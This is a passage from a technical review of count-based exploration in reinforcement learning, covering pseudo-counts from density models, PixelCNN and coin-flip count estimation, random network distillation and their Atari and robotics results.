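Pseudo-counts generalise when the density model shares information between states. For example, a model of Freeway might treat the chicken's position and the arrangement of the cars as independent. Suppose that in 1,000 frames the chicken was at the top of the screen 10 times and a particular arrangement of cars also occurred 10 times, but never both at once, so the combined screen has a true count of zero. The model gives that screen probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, and training on it once would raise both frequencies to 11/1001 and their product to about 0.000121. The pseudo-count is therefore about 4.8. A number well above zero is reasonable here because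 the agent has already reached the top ten times with other arrangements of cars. However, the same mechanism can give a high pseudo-count to a never-visited state that does matter.

### Prediction gain and information gain

Before 2016, researchers who wanted agents to explore large problems often turned to intrinsic motivation, a family of methods that reward the agent for surprise or for learning. One such reward is learning progress, the amount by which the agent's model improves after an observation. Bellemare and colleagues connected it to counts through the prediction gain, which is the rise in the log-probability of a state when the density model trains on it once:

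PG = ln ρ′ − ln ρ

Since ρ′/ρ equals e^PG, the pseudo-count can also be written as (1 − ρ′)/(e^PG − 1). Dropping the factor 1 − ρ′ gives the approximation

N̂ ≈ 1 / (e^PG − 1)

In the example with 0.02 and 0.03, PG is ln 1.5, or about 0.405, and the approximation gives 2 instead of 1.94.

Their first theorem also involves information gain. It concerns a model that averages the predictions of many candidate density models, giving each a weight that reflects how well it has predicted so far. An observation shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. Information gain, IG, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old ones, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Theorem 1 states that if all the candidates are learning-positive, then

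IG ≤ PG ≤ 1/N̂  and  PG ≤ 1/√N̂

The first inequality holds because prediction gain equals information gain plus two nonnegative terms, a further divergence between sets of weights and the average prediction gain of the candidates. The second holds because 1/N̂ equals (e^PG − 1)/(1 − ρ′), which is at least e^PG − 1, which is at least PG. The third holds because eˣ − 1 is also at least x² when x is not negative, so 1/N̂ ≥ PG². In the worked example, PG is 0.41, 1/N̂ is 0.52 and 1/√N̂ is 0.72.

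Bellemare and colleagues concluded that a bonus of 1/√N̂ should make the agent explore at least as much as a bonus equal to the information gain, because it is never smaller. They also concluded that, in the tabular setting, a fixed multiple of the information gain or prediction gain is too small to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. This follows from Kolter and Ng's result on fast-falling bonuses, because both gains are at most about 1/N.

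Both conclusions are about the size of the bonus. An upper bound cannot show that the pseudo-count ranks states by how informative visiting them would be. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper, also objected that "information" normally means information about the environment, whereas here it means information about how often the agent visits each state. An agent that keeps changing its behaviour will keep changing those frequencies, and will therefore keep collecting "information" without discovering anything about the environment.

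Viteri and colleagues give a concrete example of this objection. In their environment, the agent can first run a test that reveals whether an alarm will ever ring, or it can skip the test and keep a random display switched on. Under their add-one model, the agent receives a bonus for the display's varied output. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips the test.

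Two of the NIPS reviewers also asked why the agent should use a pseudo-count when prediction gain (PG) is available directly. The published paper addresses this with an experiment comparing bonuses of PG, 1/N̂ and 1/√N̂ across 60 Atari games. PG did well early, the three were about equal by 50 million frames, and 1/√N̂ was ahead of PG after 200 million frames. The 1/N̂ bonus performed poorly, which Bellemare and colleagues tentatively attribute to an abrupt fall from a large bonus to a small one. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation, since PG and 1/N̂ are nearly equal for large pseudo-counts, but at N̂ = 0.01 PG is only about 4.6 while 1/N̂ is 100.

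### When a pseudo-count tracks the true count

For the square-root bonus to have anything like its tabular meaning, the pseudo-count should grow in proportion to real visits. Theorem 2 gives the limiting ratio between the two. Let μ be the fraction of past steps that the agent spent in state x, and let μ′ be that fraction after one more visit. The theorem assumes that μ settles down to a limit, and that two further limits exist:

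- r, the limit of ρ/μ, which compares the model's probability with the true frequency
- ṙ, the limit of (ρ′ − ρ)/(μ′ − μ), which compares how far each of them moves after one more visit and must be positive

Then, for any state whose frequency does not go to zero,

N̂/N → (r/ṙ) × (1 − μr)/(1 − μ)

For a rare state, the last factor is close to 1 and the ratio is about r/ṙ. If the model assigns the state half its true frequency, but each visit raises that probability by twice as much as it would raise the empirical frequency, the pseudo-count approaches a quarter of the true count. A model whose probabilities rise too much after each visit therefore makes the pseudo-count too small and the bonus too large.

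A corollary covers frequency tables with a fixed amount added to each entry, such as the add-one model. For these, the ratio goes to 1 for every state that the agent keeps visiting a positive fraction of the time.

The condition on ṙ is the restrictive one. A true frequency moves by an amount proportional to 1/n after n observations, so the density model has to learn at the same rate. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with a model that updates its probabilities using a step size α:

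new ρ(x) = (1 − α) × old ρ(x) + α if the latest state is x, and (1 − α) × old ρ(x) otherwise

Setting α = 1/n at the n-th observation makes the model an ordinary frequency table. If α = n^(−2/3) instead, the probabilities still converge to the true frequencies, but ṙ is infinite, so the theorem does not apply.

The pseudo-count for this model simplifies to ρ(1 − α)/α. For α = n^(−2/3), the pseudo-count total is about n^(2/3). After a million steps, a state that the agent visits 1% of the time has a true count of 10,000 and a pseudo-count of about 100. After a billion steps, the true count is 10 million and the pseudo-count is about 10,000. The ratio of pseudo-count to true count falls from 1/100 to 1/1000, so no constant coefficient can correct for it. Bellemare and colleagues note that such pseudo-counts may still be useful, even though they are not on the same scale as real counts.

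A constant step size would be worse. With α = 0.01, no pseudo-count could exceed 99, so the bonus would never approach zero. The bonus would also rise for a state that the agent stopped visiting, because each observation of another state would reduce ρ by 1%. One of the NIPS reviewers suspected that something similar could happen in the paper's experiments, because the definition allows one state's pseudo-count to fall when the model trains on another state, whereas a true count never falls.

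Theorem 2 also applies only to infinitely long sequences with stable frequencies, whereas a learning agent keeps changing its policy and, with it, the frequencies. Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) extended the analysis to finite times in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*. They found that the ratio stays between two constants if the model's probabilities and their changes always stay within constant factors of the true values. They consider this condition unrealistic for individual states in a large problem and more plausible for groups of similar states.

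### A density model for Atari screens

The 2016 experiments used a simplified version of a density model that Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie had tested on predicting Atari screens (*Skip Context Tree Switching*, 2014). The model belongs to a family of methods, developed for sequences of symbols such as text, that predict each symbol from its context, the symbols before it. Context tree switching (CTS) uses Bayesian averaging to determine how much of the context to use.

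To apply CTS to images, Bellemare and colleagues first convert each frame to greyscale and shrink it to 42 by 42 pixels, with eight shades (3 bits) per pixel. The model then goes through the 1,764 pixels in order. Each location has its own CTS predictor, which gives a probability for the pixel's shade based on some, all or none of four neighbours: the pixel to the left and the three nearest pixels in the row above. The probability of the frame is the product of these pixel probabilities.

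notebook.community's *density modelling tutorial* demonstrates the value of this context on 20 full-size colour frames of Freeway. Better predictions allow shorter codes, so the number of bytes needed per frame measures how good a model is. A CTS model without context needs 11,588 bytes and one with the four neighbours 674, compared with 1,268 for PNG, an ordinary image format. (PNG compresses each frame separately, whereas the CTS model learns from earlier frames.) Random images drawn from these models look little like Freeway, however, and the tutorial attributes this to a focus on details at the expense of overall structure.

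Bellemare and colleagues chose CTS because it stores counts of shades and contexts, which lets it learn very quickly, although better image models already existed in 2016. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* that CTS can also compute ρ′ without carrying out the extra training step.

Proposition 1, in the paper's appendix, applies Theorem 2 to models of this kind, which multiply the probabilities of separate factors. If the model for each pixel converges to the true frequencies at the right rate, then the ratio of pseudo-count to true count has a definite limit. When the model treats pixels as independent, the result simplifies to

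N̂ ≈ n(1 − P) / Σᵢ (1/pᵢ − 1)

where n is the number of frames seen, pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th pixel's shade, and P is the product of all the pᵢ. A pixel that never changes has pᵢ = 1 and adds nothing to the sum. A pixel with a shade that occurs in 1% of frames adds 99.

Suppose the chicken covers four pixels and has been at the top in 1,000 of 100,000 frames, and that everything else on the screen is constant. Each of the four pixels adds 99, so the pseudo-count is about 250, a quarter of the true count, because the model treats one rare event as four. A model that uses neighbouring pixels can learn that the first chicken pixel is always followed by the others. Only the first is then improbable, and the pseudo-count rises to about 1,000.

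For such context-dependent pixels, the formula in the appendix appears to contain a mistake. For example, suppose all four combinations of two black-and-white pixels are equally common, and a model predicts the second pixel from the first. This model reproduces the true frequencies exactly, so the ratio must be 1, but the printed formula gives 1.5. The proof treats the frequency of a shade in a given context as an average over all n frames, when it is an average only over the frames in which that context occurred. Dividing each pixel's term in ṙ by the frequency of its context gives the correct ratio of 1. The mistake does not affect the main claim, that a definite limit exists.

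### The Freeway test

Bellemare and colleagues first tested the pseudo-count without a learning agent. They ran a fixed policy in Freeway that left the chicken at the bottom of the screen for 250,000 frames, moved it up for the next 250,000, and then repeated both periods. After each crossing, the game returns the chicken to the start. They tracked the pseudo-counts for the chicken at the very top and at its start position. The cars were in different places each time, so a useful pseudo-count had to generalise across their positions.

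By the end, the chicken had been at the start position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-count for the top was almost zero at the first crossing, rose roughly in line with further crossings, and always stayed below the pseudo-count for the start. The pseudo-counts were therefore in the right order despite the long periods of waiting.

The magnitudes were less accurate. Both pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts, and their ratio did not match the true ratio of about 109 to 1. The pseudo-count for the top also rose slightly during the second waiting period, when the chicken never went there, because screens with the chicken at the top and at the bottom share most of their content.

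Bellemare and colleagues explain both discrepancies with their asymptotic analysis. Each moving car adds unpredictable pixels, which lower the pseudo-count by an amount that varies between screens. A scaling factor common to all screens would do little harm, since adjusting the bonus coefficient can compensate for it. Factors that vary between screens are a bigger problem because they give equally familiar screens different bonuses. The test shows that the construction can work, but it covers only two situations in one game, under a policy that alternates between two actions, so it does not measure how reliable the construction is.

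### Results on Atari in 2016

For the main experiments, the bonus was

0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01)

The added 0.01 keeps the bonus finite, with a maximum of 0.5 for a completely new screen. The bonus is about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 100. A DQN agent receives a reward of at most 1 for any increase in the score. The bonus depends only on the screen, unlike the MBIE-EB bonus, which also depends on the action. The coefficient of 0.05 came from a coarse search over values, not from theory.

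From the 60 available games, Bellemare and colleagues chose five in which ε-greedy exploration is inefficient, and they averaged results over 5 trials. Their agent was Double DQN, a variant of DQN, but they mixed its Q-learning target with the Monte Carlo return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent went on to collect in that episode. Ordinary Q-learning carries a bonus back only one step per update, whereas the mixed target carries it back to much earlier decisions in a single update.

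The agent with the bonus made fast progress in several of the games, especially Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. Optimistic initialisation, which starts all values high instead of adding a bonus, helped in Freeway but otherwise performed about as well as plain DQN.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level after 50 million frames, compared with 2 for the agent without it. Bellemare and colleagues counted the rooms by reading the room number from the game's memory, which the agent could not see. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, when one run was consistently scoring 6,600. These were the highest scores anyone had reported for the game.

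These scores depended on the Monte Carlo return as well as the bonus. Without the Monte Carlo return, the agent still explored far more than one with no bonus, but its value estimates soon became inaccurate and its performance fell quickly. Ostrovski and colleagues later confirmed that the mixed update matters most in games with the sparsest rewards. Because scores depend on the rest of the agent, it is hard to attribute them to a particular bonus, so *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) compared several bonuses using the same agent.

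In a second set of experiments, Bellemare and colleagues trained A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) on all 60 games, with and without the bonus. A3C learns a policy and a value function separately and collects experience in several copies of the game at once. The version with the bonus, called A3C+, used a smaller bonus coefficient of 0.01. They counted a game as a failure if the agent's score was less than 50% better than random play. A3C failed on 15 games and A3C+ on 10.

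The average scores after 200 million frames, with sticky actions, show large effects in both directions:

| Game | A3C | A3C+ |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 27 |
| Enduro | 0 | 749 |
| Kangaroo | 47 | 5,476 |
| Zaxxon | 121 | 7,956 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 |
| Time Pilot | 7,417 | 3,816 |
| H.E.R.O. | 32,613 | 15,077 |
| Up and Down | 34,363 | 8,706 |

The bonus greatly improved A3C's scores in several games where it had learned almost nothing, but cut them by half or more in some where it was already doing well. Across all the games, Bellemare and colleagues report a slightly higher median score for A3C+ and a clear advantage on at least a quarter of them. But in their table of final scores, which also includes DQN, A3C has the best score in 26 games and A3C+ in 24. The bonus was useful in games where the agent would otherwise find no reward, but there was little reason to add it to an agent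 that already explored adequately.

A3C+ also did much worse than the DQN agent in Montezuma's Revenge, averaging 143 points. Part of the reason was a common training convention that treats each lost life as the end of an episode. When Bellemare and colleagues dropped this convention, the average rose to 1,127, still well below the 3,439 that the DQN agent reached in half as many frames.

### What the 2016 paper left open

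Bellemare and colleagues left open where the generalisation comes from. A density model implicitly defines a metric of how similar two states are, which determines which states share a count. For CTS, this metric depends on the shades of pixels and their neighbours, which may be unrelated to what matters in the game. They suggested that understanding the metric better would let designers tailor the density model to the exploration problem.

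To study pseudo-counts, Ali Taïga and colleagues grouped states if the density model always gives them nearly the same probability and adjusts those probabilities by nearly the same amount. A state's pseudo-count is always higher than the count of its entire group, although they had expected it to equal that count divided by the number of states in the group.

Suppose a room has 10 cells, the model gives each the same probability, and the agent has spent 100 of its 1,000 steps there. The pseudo-count of each cell is about 110, slightly more than the room's total of 100. If the agent has spent 900 of the 1,000 steps there, the pseudo-count of each cell is about 8,200, more than eight times the total number of steps. The error arises because the two defining equations assume that observing x adds one to the count of x and changes no other count, whereas in this model one visit to a cell raises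 the probability of all ten. Ali Taïga and colleagues derive a corrected formula, which requires a second trial update of the density model at every step.

The similarity measure can also be too fine. The appendix of *SUN* (2026) tests a simpler pseudo-count, the number of earlier states within a fixed radius, in problems small enough for true counts. For most radii, training with pseudo-counts covered the problem about as well as training with true counts. With a very small radius, almost every count was one, so the counts no longer distinguished new states from familiar ones. Too large a radius also makes the counts equal, because every state is then a neighbour of every other.

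The second question was about mismatched learning speeds. CTS learns from a single frame, while DQN needs many updates to change its values, so the bonus for a screen can shrink before the agent's policy has responded to it. The Monte Carlo return reduces the delay without removing it. Bellemare and colleagues proposed designing value functions and density models to suit each other.

The density model and the agent's value function can also differ in resolution. Ali Taïga and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of nine rooms, with a reward in the far corner. Their density model gave all the cells in a room the same probability, while the agent kept separate values for each cell. The bonus encouraged the agent to enter new rooms but didn't help it cross them. With too few random actions, the agent failed completely, whereas an agent with true counts did well in most settings. In the first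 10,000 steps, however, the agent with pseudo-counts collected more reward because it didn't stop to try every action in every cell.

For continuous states, such as the angles of a robot's joints, a density model gives a probability density, which can be greater than 1 and depends on the units of measurement. The factor 1 − ρ′ in the pseudo-count formula can then be negative. The approximation based on prediction gain avoids this problem because it depends only on the ratio ρ′/ρ, in which the units cancel.

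The density model must also meet three requirements that Ostrovski and colleagues list: it must be learning-positive, train on each state exactly once and in order, and use a learning rate that falls as 1/n. It must also be fast enough to evaluate at every step. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) concludes that these requirements make pseudo-counts hard to approximate in practice. CTS comes close to meeting them because it is built from counts. Neural networks, including PixelCNN, the more powerful image model that Ostrovski and colleagues tried next, usually train on shuffled batches with learning rates that do not fall as 1/n.

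## Estimating counts with neural networks

Ostrovski and colleagues replaced CTS with PixelCNN to find out whether a better image model leads to better exploration, even though neural networks don't learn in the way that pseudo-count theory requires. PixelCNN predicts each pixel's shade from the pixels above it and to its left. Later researchers dropped the density model and looked for other quantities that a network can learn and that depend on how often the agent has visited a state.

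### PixelCNN pseudo-counts

The theory and the usual training of neural networks conflict on three points:

| | Pseudo-count theory | Neural network training |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Each state exactly once, in the order the agent meets it | Random batches from a varied dataset, so that the network doesn't forget older screens |
| Learning speed | The prediction gain must fall as 1/n | The learning rate must suit the optimiser and may have to stay constant |
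| Effect of one update | Never lowers the probability of the state | Can overshoot and lower it |

Ostrovski and colleagues cut PixelCNN from the usual 15 processing blocks with 128 feature maps each to 2 blocks with 16 each, so that two evaluations and one update at every step would not take too much computation.

PixelCNN trained on screens in the order the agent saw them, as the theory requires. With some tuning, it learned as reliably from consecutive screens as from shuffled ones. Training in order also saved computation, because the update that produces the recoding probability ρ′ is the model's next training step, so the program never has to undo it.

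On the other two points they patched the formula. A constant learning rate of 0.001 gave one of the lowest errors on a million frames of random play, but with a constant rate the prediction gain never dies away. They therefore multiply the gain by 0.1/√n, where n is the number of updates so far. They also replace negative gains with zero, so a screen whose probability falls gets no bonus. The pseudo-count becomes

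N̂ = 1 / (exp(0.1 n^(−1/2) × max(PG, 0)) − 1)

and the bonus is 1/√N̂, with the total reward clipped to lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose training on a screen once raises its log-probability by 0.5. Without the extra factor, the pseudo-count would be about 1.5 and the bonus about 0.8, however long the agent had been training. With it, the pseudo-count is about 2,000 and the bonus is 0.022 at step 10,000. At step 1,000,000, the same gain gives a pseudo-count of about 20,000 and a bonus of 0.007.

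The bonus therefore shrinks with time for every state, including new ones. A tabular agent gets the same bonus for a new room whether it finds the room early or late in training, but the PixelCNN agent needs a gain of 5 at step 1,000,000 to get the bonus that a gain of 0.5 produced at step 10,000. At any given step the factor is the same for all screens, so it doesn't change how they rank, but it makes the bonus smaller relative to the task reward.

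The factor doesn't restore proportional counting either. If the gain for a regularly visited screen settles at a constant, the screen's pseudo-count grows as √n, while its true count grows as n. Ostrovski and colleagues chose the schedule because it gave the best exploration on games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

It worked well in practice. They trained DQN agents on 57 Atari games and compared PixelCNN with a CTS bonus computed in the same online fashion. By maximum score, the PixelCNN agent did better on 52 games. By the area under the learning curve, which also rewards fast learning, it did better on 51. On the seven games with the hardest exploration and sparse rewards, the maximum scores over 150 million frames, averaged over three runs, were as follows (the DQN scores come from earlier publications):

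| Game | DQN | DQN + CTS | DQN + PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 498 | 859 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Pitfall! | −286 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Solaris | 3,483 | 2,864 | 5,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 82 | 1,356 |

The exception that stands out is Montezuma's Revenge, where the simpler model still had the higher score.

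### The mixed Monte Carlo update

Both agents with a bonus also used the mixed Monte Carlo update from the 2016 work, whereas the plain DQN agent used ordinary Q-learning. An improvement over DQN could therefore come from either change. For a stored step in which the agent took action a in state s, the update works like this:

1. Compute the one-step target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where r includes the bonus, and subtract the current Q(s, a) to get the one-step error.
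2. Compute the Monte Carlo return from this step onwards, including the bonuses, and subtract the current Q(s, a) to get the Monte Carlo error.
3. Average the two errors, with weight 1 − τ on the first and τ on the second.
4. Move Q(s, a) by the step size times this average.

Suppose all Q-values are zero, and the agent reaches a screen with a bonus of 0.5 twenty steps after some action. With γ = 0.99, the Monte Carlo return for that action is 0.41. With τ = 0.1, the mixed target is 0.041 the first time the agent learns from the step. The one-step target stays at zero until at least 20 other updates have carried the bonus back through the steps in between, and by then the screen may no longer earn a bonus.

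The return isn't known until the episode ends, so Ostrovski and colleagues set it to zero for steps from the latest episode. A more basic problem is that the return reflects what the agent did at the time, including its mistakes, so it pulls the estimates towards the value of old behaviour. This can keep Q-learning from converging to the optimal policy.

To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained agents with both, either or neither of the bonus and the mixed update. In Bank Heist and Time Pilot, the mixed update alone accounted for most or all of the improvement over DQN. In Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, it accounted for most of the drop in performance. In H.E.R.O., the benefits of the two changes added up. In the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither change helped much alone, but together they produced rapid progress. So in many games, the difference between the agent with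 both changes and DQN was largely unrelated to exploration. The comparison between PixelCNN and CTS doesn't have this problem, because both agents used the mixed update.

Ostrovski and colleagues also added the bonus to Reactor, a newer agent with its own method for learning from many steps at once. To save time, they computed the bonus on a random quarter of the steps. The bonus sped up learning on a broad range of games, but Reactor didn't make full use of it in the hardest ones. They suspect the cause is Reactor's learning rule, which largely discards sequences of actions that its current policy would be unlikely to take. Lucky discoveries usually come from such sequences.

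### Better image models and larger bonuses

PixelCNN's advantage over CTS seems to come from a less noisy exploration bonus. Over 5,000 training steps in Montezuma's Revenge, PixelCNN's prediction gains were lower, varied less from one screen to the next, and peaked more sharply at rare events. A smooth, low bonus distracts the agent less in games where it needs no help exploring.

One possible explanation was that PixelCNN uses the same weights everywhere on the screen, so what it learns about a skull in one place also applies elsewhere. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this with a version of CTS that shares one predictor across all locations instead of using a separate one for each. In games with frequent rewards, such as Q*bert and Zaxxon, this version hurt performance about as little as PixelCNN did. In Gravitar, Private Eye and Venture, it did no better than ordinary CTS. Sharing across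 locations explains why PixelCNN does less damage in easy games, but not why it explores better in hard ones.

Some of the benefit came from the bonus not behaving like a true count. PixelCNN's learning rate is constant, so the model keeps adapting to recent screens, and a big change, such as entering another room, is always somewhat unexpected and keeps earning a bonus. These lasting bonuses served as milestones that the agent learned to return to. In Montezuma's Revenge, it regularly revisited one side of a room with torches that offered no reward, where a bonus based on true counts would have faded long before.

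Ostrovski and colleagues also tried replacing the constant 0.1 in the formula with 1 and 10. The bonus grows roughly as the square root of this constant, so raising it to 10 makes the bonus about ten times as large. Agents reached their best scores sooner, and individual runs set records of 6,600 in Montezuma's Revenge, 39,000 in Private Eye, 1,500 in Venture and 900 in Gravitar. But learning could become unstable and long-term performance could suffer. The program also clips the total reward at 1. With the constant at 10, every gain above about 6.9 produces the maximum reward at step 10,000, so the bonus no longer distinguishes between such gains.

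In a further test, agents trained on the bonus alone, with no task reward, still achieved high game scores. This suggests that reaching new screens and scoring points require much the same behaviour in some of these games.

### Counts from the agent's own features

A density model of screens treats every visible difference as potentially important. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues, 2017) instead counts the features the agent already uses to estimate values, because designers choose them for their relevance to the task. Its density model multiplies the frequencies of the features, estimating each one as (N + ½)/(t + 1), where N is the number of times the feature has had its current value in t steps. The method then applies the usual pseudo-count formula. Suppose there are three yes-or-no features and the agent has seen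 only the combination (0, 1, 0), three times. Its pseudo-count is 3.07, close to the true count. The unseen combination (1, 1, 0), which differs in one feature, has a pseudo-count of 0.49, and (1, 0, 1), which differs in all three, has 0.08.

This agent, which used hand-designed Atari features and a linear value function, averaged 2,745 points in Montezuma's Revenge after 100 million frames, compared with 400 for the same agent with ε-greedy exploration. In Venture it scored 1,169, compared with zero. But in Freeway it scored nothing with the bonus coefficient used for the other games. Many of the features in Freeway describe the traffic, and Martin and colleagues found that the agent stood still and collected bonuses for new arrangements of cars. Lowering the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.035 fixed this. The method also needs a fixed set of features, so it doesn't apply directly to a deep network,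 whose features change as it learns.

*Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2018) obtains a count from another learnable quantity, the successor representation. For a state s, this lists the expected discounted number of future visits to every state when the agent starts from s. Once fully learned, these numbers add up to 1/(1 − γ) for any s, because the agent is in exactly one state at each time step. During learning, however, the estimates start at zero and rise with each update, so the sum is lower for states that the agent has rarely visited. The bonus is one divided by this sum.

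To analyse this, Machado and colleagues study a simplified version that adds one imaginary transition out of the problem to each state's record. If every state has n visits and γ = 0.95, the sum is (n + 1)/(1 + 0.05n), which is 1 before any visits, 7.3 after 10, 16.8 after 100 and 20 in the limit. The bonus falls from 1 to 0.14, 0.06 and finally 0.05. Their theorem for unequal counts is much looser, placing (1 + γ) minus the sum between γ/(n + 1) − γ²/(1 − γ) and γ/(n + 1). With γ = 0.95, these bounds are 18 apart, while the term that contains the count never exceeds 0.95, so the theorem gives little information about how the sum depends on the count.

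The experiments give better support. In RiverSwim, the six-state chain with a current, the learned sum rose with the number of visits n, at a rate between √n and n. In Atari, a deep version of the agent averaged 1,395 points in Montezuma's Revenge after 100 million frames, compared with zero for the same network without the bonus and its extra modules. The gain was smaller in Venture, where the agent scored 1,349 and the network without the bonus scored 1,220. In Gravitar, the network without the bonus did better, scoring 1,078 against the agent's 457.

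### Counting with coin flips

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, by Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), derives a count from random noise. Each time the agent visits a state, the program flips a fair coin and records +1 or −1. After n visits, let z be the average of the n results. The expected value of z is zero, but z itself rarely is, and it tends to be further from zero when n is small. Its expected square is

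E[z²] = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[cᵢcⱼ] = n/n² = 1/n

where cᵢ is the i-th result. The products of different flips average to zero, and each of the n squares is 1. The average square of z is therefore exactly one divided by the visit count.

For n = 4, the 16 equally likely sequences of flips give these results:

| Number of +1s | Probability | z | z² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2/16 | −1 or 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 8/16 | −½ or ½ | ¼ |
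| 2 | 6/16 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of z² is 2/16 × 1 + 8/16 × ¼ = ¼, which is correct for four visits. But an estimate from a single coin is unreliable. It gives the correct count only half the time, and otherwise gives a count of one or infinity. The method therefore flips d coins at each visit and averages the d values of z². Lobel and colleagues use 20 coins.

With 20 coins, the typical error of the estimate of 1/n is about 27% when n is 4 and 32% when n is large. The bonus is proportional to the square root of this estimate, so its percentage error is roughly half as large. After one visit the estimate is exact, because 1 and −1 both square to 1. Other distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, such as the standard normal, would also give the right expected value, but Lobel and colleagues prove that none gives a less variable estimate than coin flips.

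A program that can tell states apart could of course just count them. The coins are useful because they turn counting into a prediction task for a neural network. The program stores each visited state together with its 20 flips, and trains a network to predict the flips from the state, with squared error as the loss. The flips are random, so the network can't succeed. If the same state appears four times with four different sets of flips, the output with the lowest error is their average, which is z for each coin. The bonus is then

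b(s) = √((1/d) Σⱼ fⱼ(s)²) ≈ 1/√N(s)

where fⱼ(s) is the network's output for the j-th coin.

This avoids the restrictions of density models. The flips for a visit never change, so the network can train on the same visit a hundred times, in any order, without raising the count. The learning rate doesn't need to follow a particular schedule, because the correct count depends on the data rather than on how fast the network learns. The output doesn't have to be a probability, so the designer can use any kind of network.

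The network also generalises to states it hasn't seen. Lobel and colleagues derive a formula for how a linear model with one coin does this. If the agent has visited the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) four times each, the formula gives each a count of 4, the same as a table of visit counts. The unvisited state (½, ½), halfway between them, gets a count of 8 because all eight visits contribute to its estimate. When every state has its own feature, the formula reduces to exact counting. Deep networks have no such formula, and which states share visits depends on the architecture and training.

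Rarely visited states matter most for exploration, but random batches contain mostly familiar ones. The program therefore samples states more often if they have a low estimated count or if it has seldom trained on them. All visits to the same state soon become equally likely to be sampled, so the correct estimate for that state doesn't change.

The other refinement deals with states the network hasn't trained on yet. Its output for them tends to be near zero, which would imply a huge count and almost no bonus. Lobel and colleagues add the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that its average square is 1. A new state then starts with a count of about 1, and training gradually cancels the random part. When they set all the flips to zero to isolate the random part's effect, states seen for the first time still got a large bonus, but all others got almost none.

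### How accurate the counts are

Lobel and colleagues measured the accuracy of the bonuses in a 42-by-42 grid that the agent sees only as an image. After 100,000 steps, they compared the bonuses with the true visit counts. The coin-flip bonuses were close to 1/√N. PixelCNN's bonuses had the wrong scale and were the same for states visited once and 25 times. The coin-flip network was again more accurate in a taxi game where a random policy reached about 6,500 different states.

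PixelCNN's bonus had worked well on Atari, so its failure in these tests suggests that a bonus can be useful on Atari without resembling a count. The tests also favoured the coin-flip method, because each image corresponds to exactly one state and states recur often. They show that a network can recover counts when states repeat, but do not establish whether it generalises sensibly when every screen is new.

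Accurate counts did lead to better exploration in several tasks. Lobel and colleagues compared their bonus with random network distillation (RND), a popular bonus that measures how badly a network predicts the output of another, fixed network:

- In the grid, the two bonuses did about equally well, and both the PixelCNN agent and an agent without a bonus did worse. When the environment replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, the coin-flip bonus was ahead.
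- On nine tasks in which a simulated robot arm pushes, slides or lifts an object, the coin-flip bonus did better than RND on six and tied on one.
- On five harder control tasks, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robotic hand with four jobs, it did better than RND on four. The lead was largest on the two tasks where an agent without a bonus never found a reward.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, the coin-flip, PixelCNN and RND bonuses performed about equally well. The coin-flip bonus was ahead of RND only when Lobel and colleagues made sticky actions more frequent than usual.

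The results under noise fit tabular theory, where the 1/√N bonus compensates for random outcomes. A deterministic grid has no random outcomes, so a slowly falling bonus has no obvious advantage there.

This method can need a lot of memory because the network can count only the visits that are still in storage. If a familiar state drops out, it eventually looks new again. For Montezuma's Revenge, Lobel and colleagues stored 20 million entries and reserved 160 gigabytes of memory, ten times as much as for the other experiments. Storing 5 million entries worked almost as well.

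### Random network distillation

RND is simpler than any of these methods. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) train a predictor network to reproduce the output of a target network with fixed random weights. As *HAC Explore* (2021) describes it, the target assigns each state a random code, and the bonus is proportional to the predictor's squared error. The error should be small for states the predictor has trained on often. Burda and colleagues reported that RND was the first method to exceed average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and their agent occasionally finished the first level.

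Unlike coin flipping, RND gives a state the same target at every visit, so a predictor with enough capacity and training could match it perfectly after a single visit. The error measures how far training has progressed, and training can continue without new visits. In the simplest case, where each visit brings one update that removes 10% of the prediction error for that state alone, the squared error falls to 12% of its initial value after 10 visits and below a billionth of it after 100. A bonus of 1/√N would fall to 32% and 10%. The RND curve would change with the learning rate and network. Two new states can also earn different bonuses, because some targets happen to be closer to the predictor's initial output.

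There is therefore no general formula for converting an RND error into a count. In Lobel and colleagues' grid, the RND bonus followed the true counts on average, and did so better than the PixelCNN bonus, but it had far more scatter than the coin-flip bonus. For frequently visited states, it fell faster than 1/√N.

Some later variants try to repair this by making the target impossible to match. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses several fixed random networks as targets instead of one, and reports more consistent bonuses than RND when the data cover all states evenly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target from a normal distribution, which resembles coin flipping and allows a calculation of how the bonus falls as visits increase. The calculation assumes that the targets for different states are independent,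 but a network produces the distributions' parameters, so similar states can have similar targets.

### MERCI: counting in language-model training

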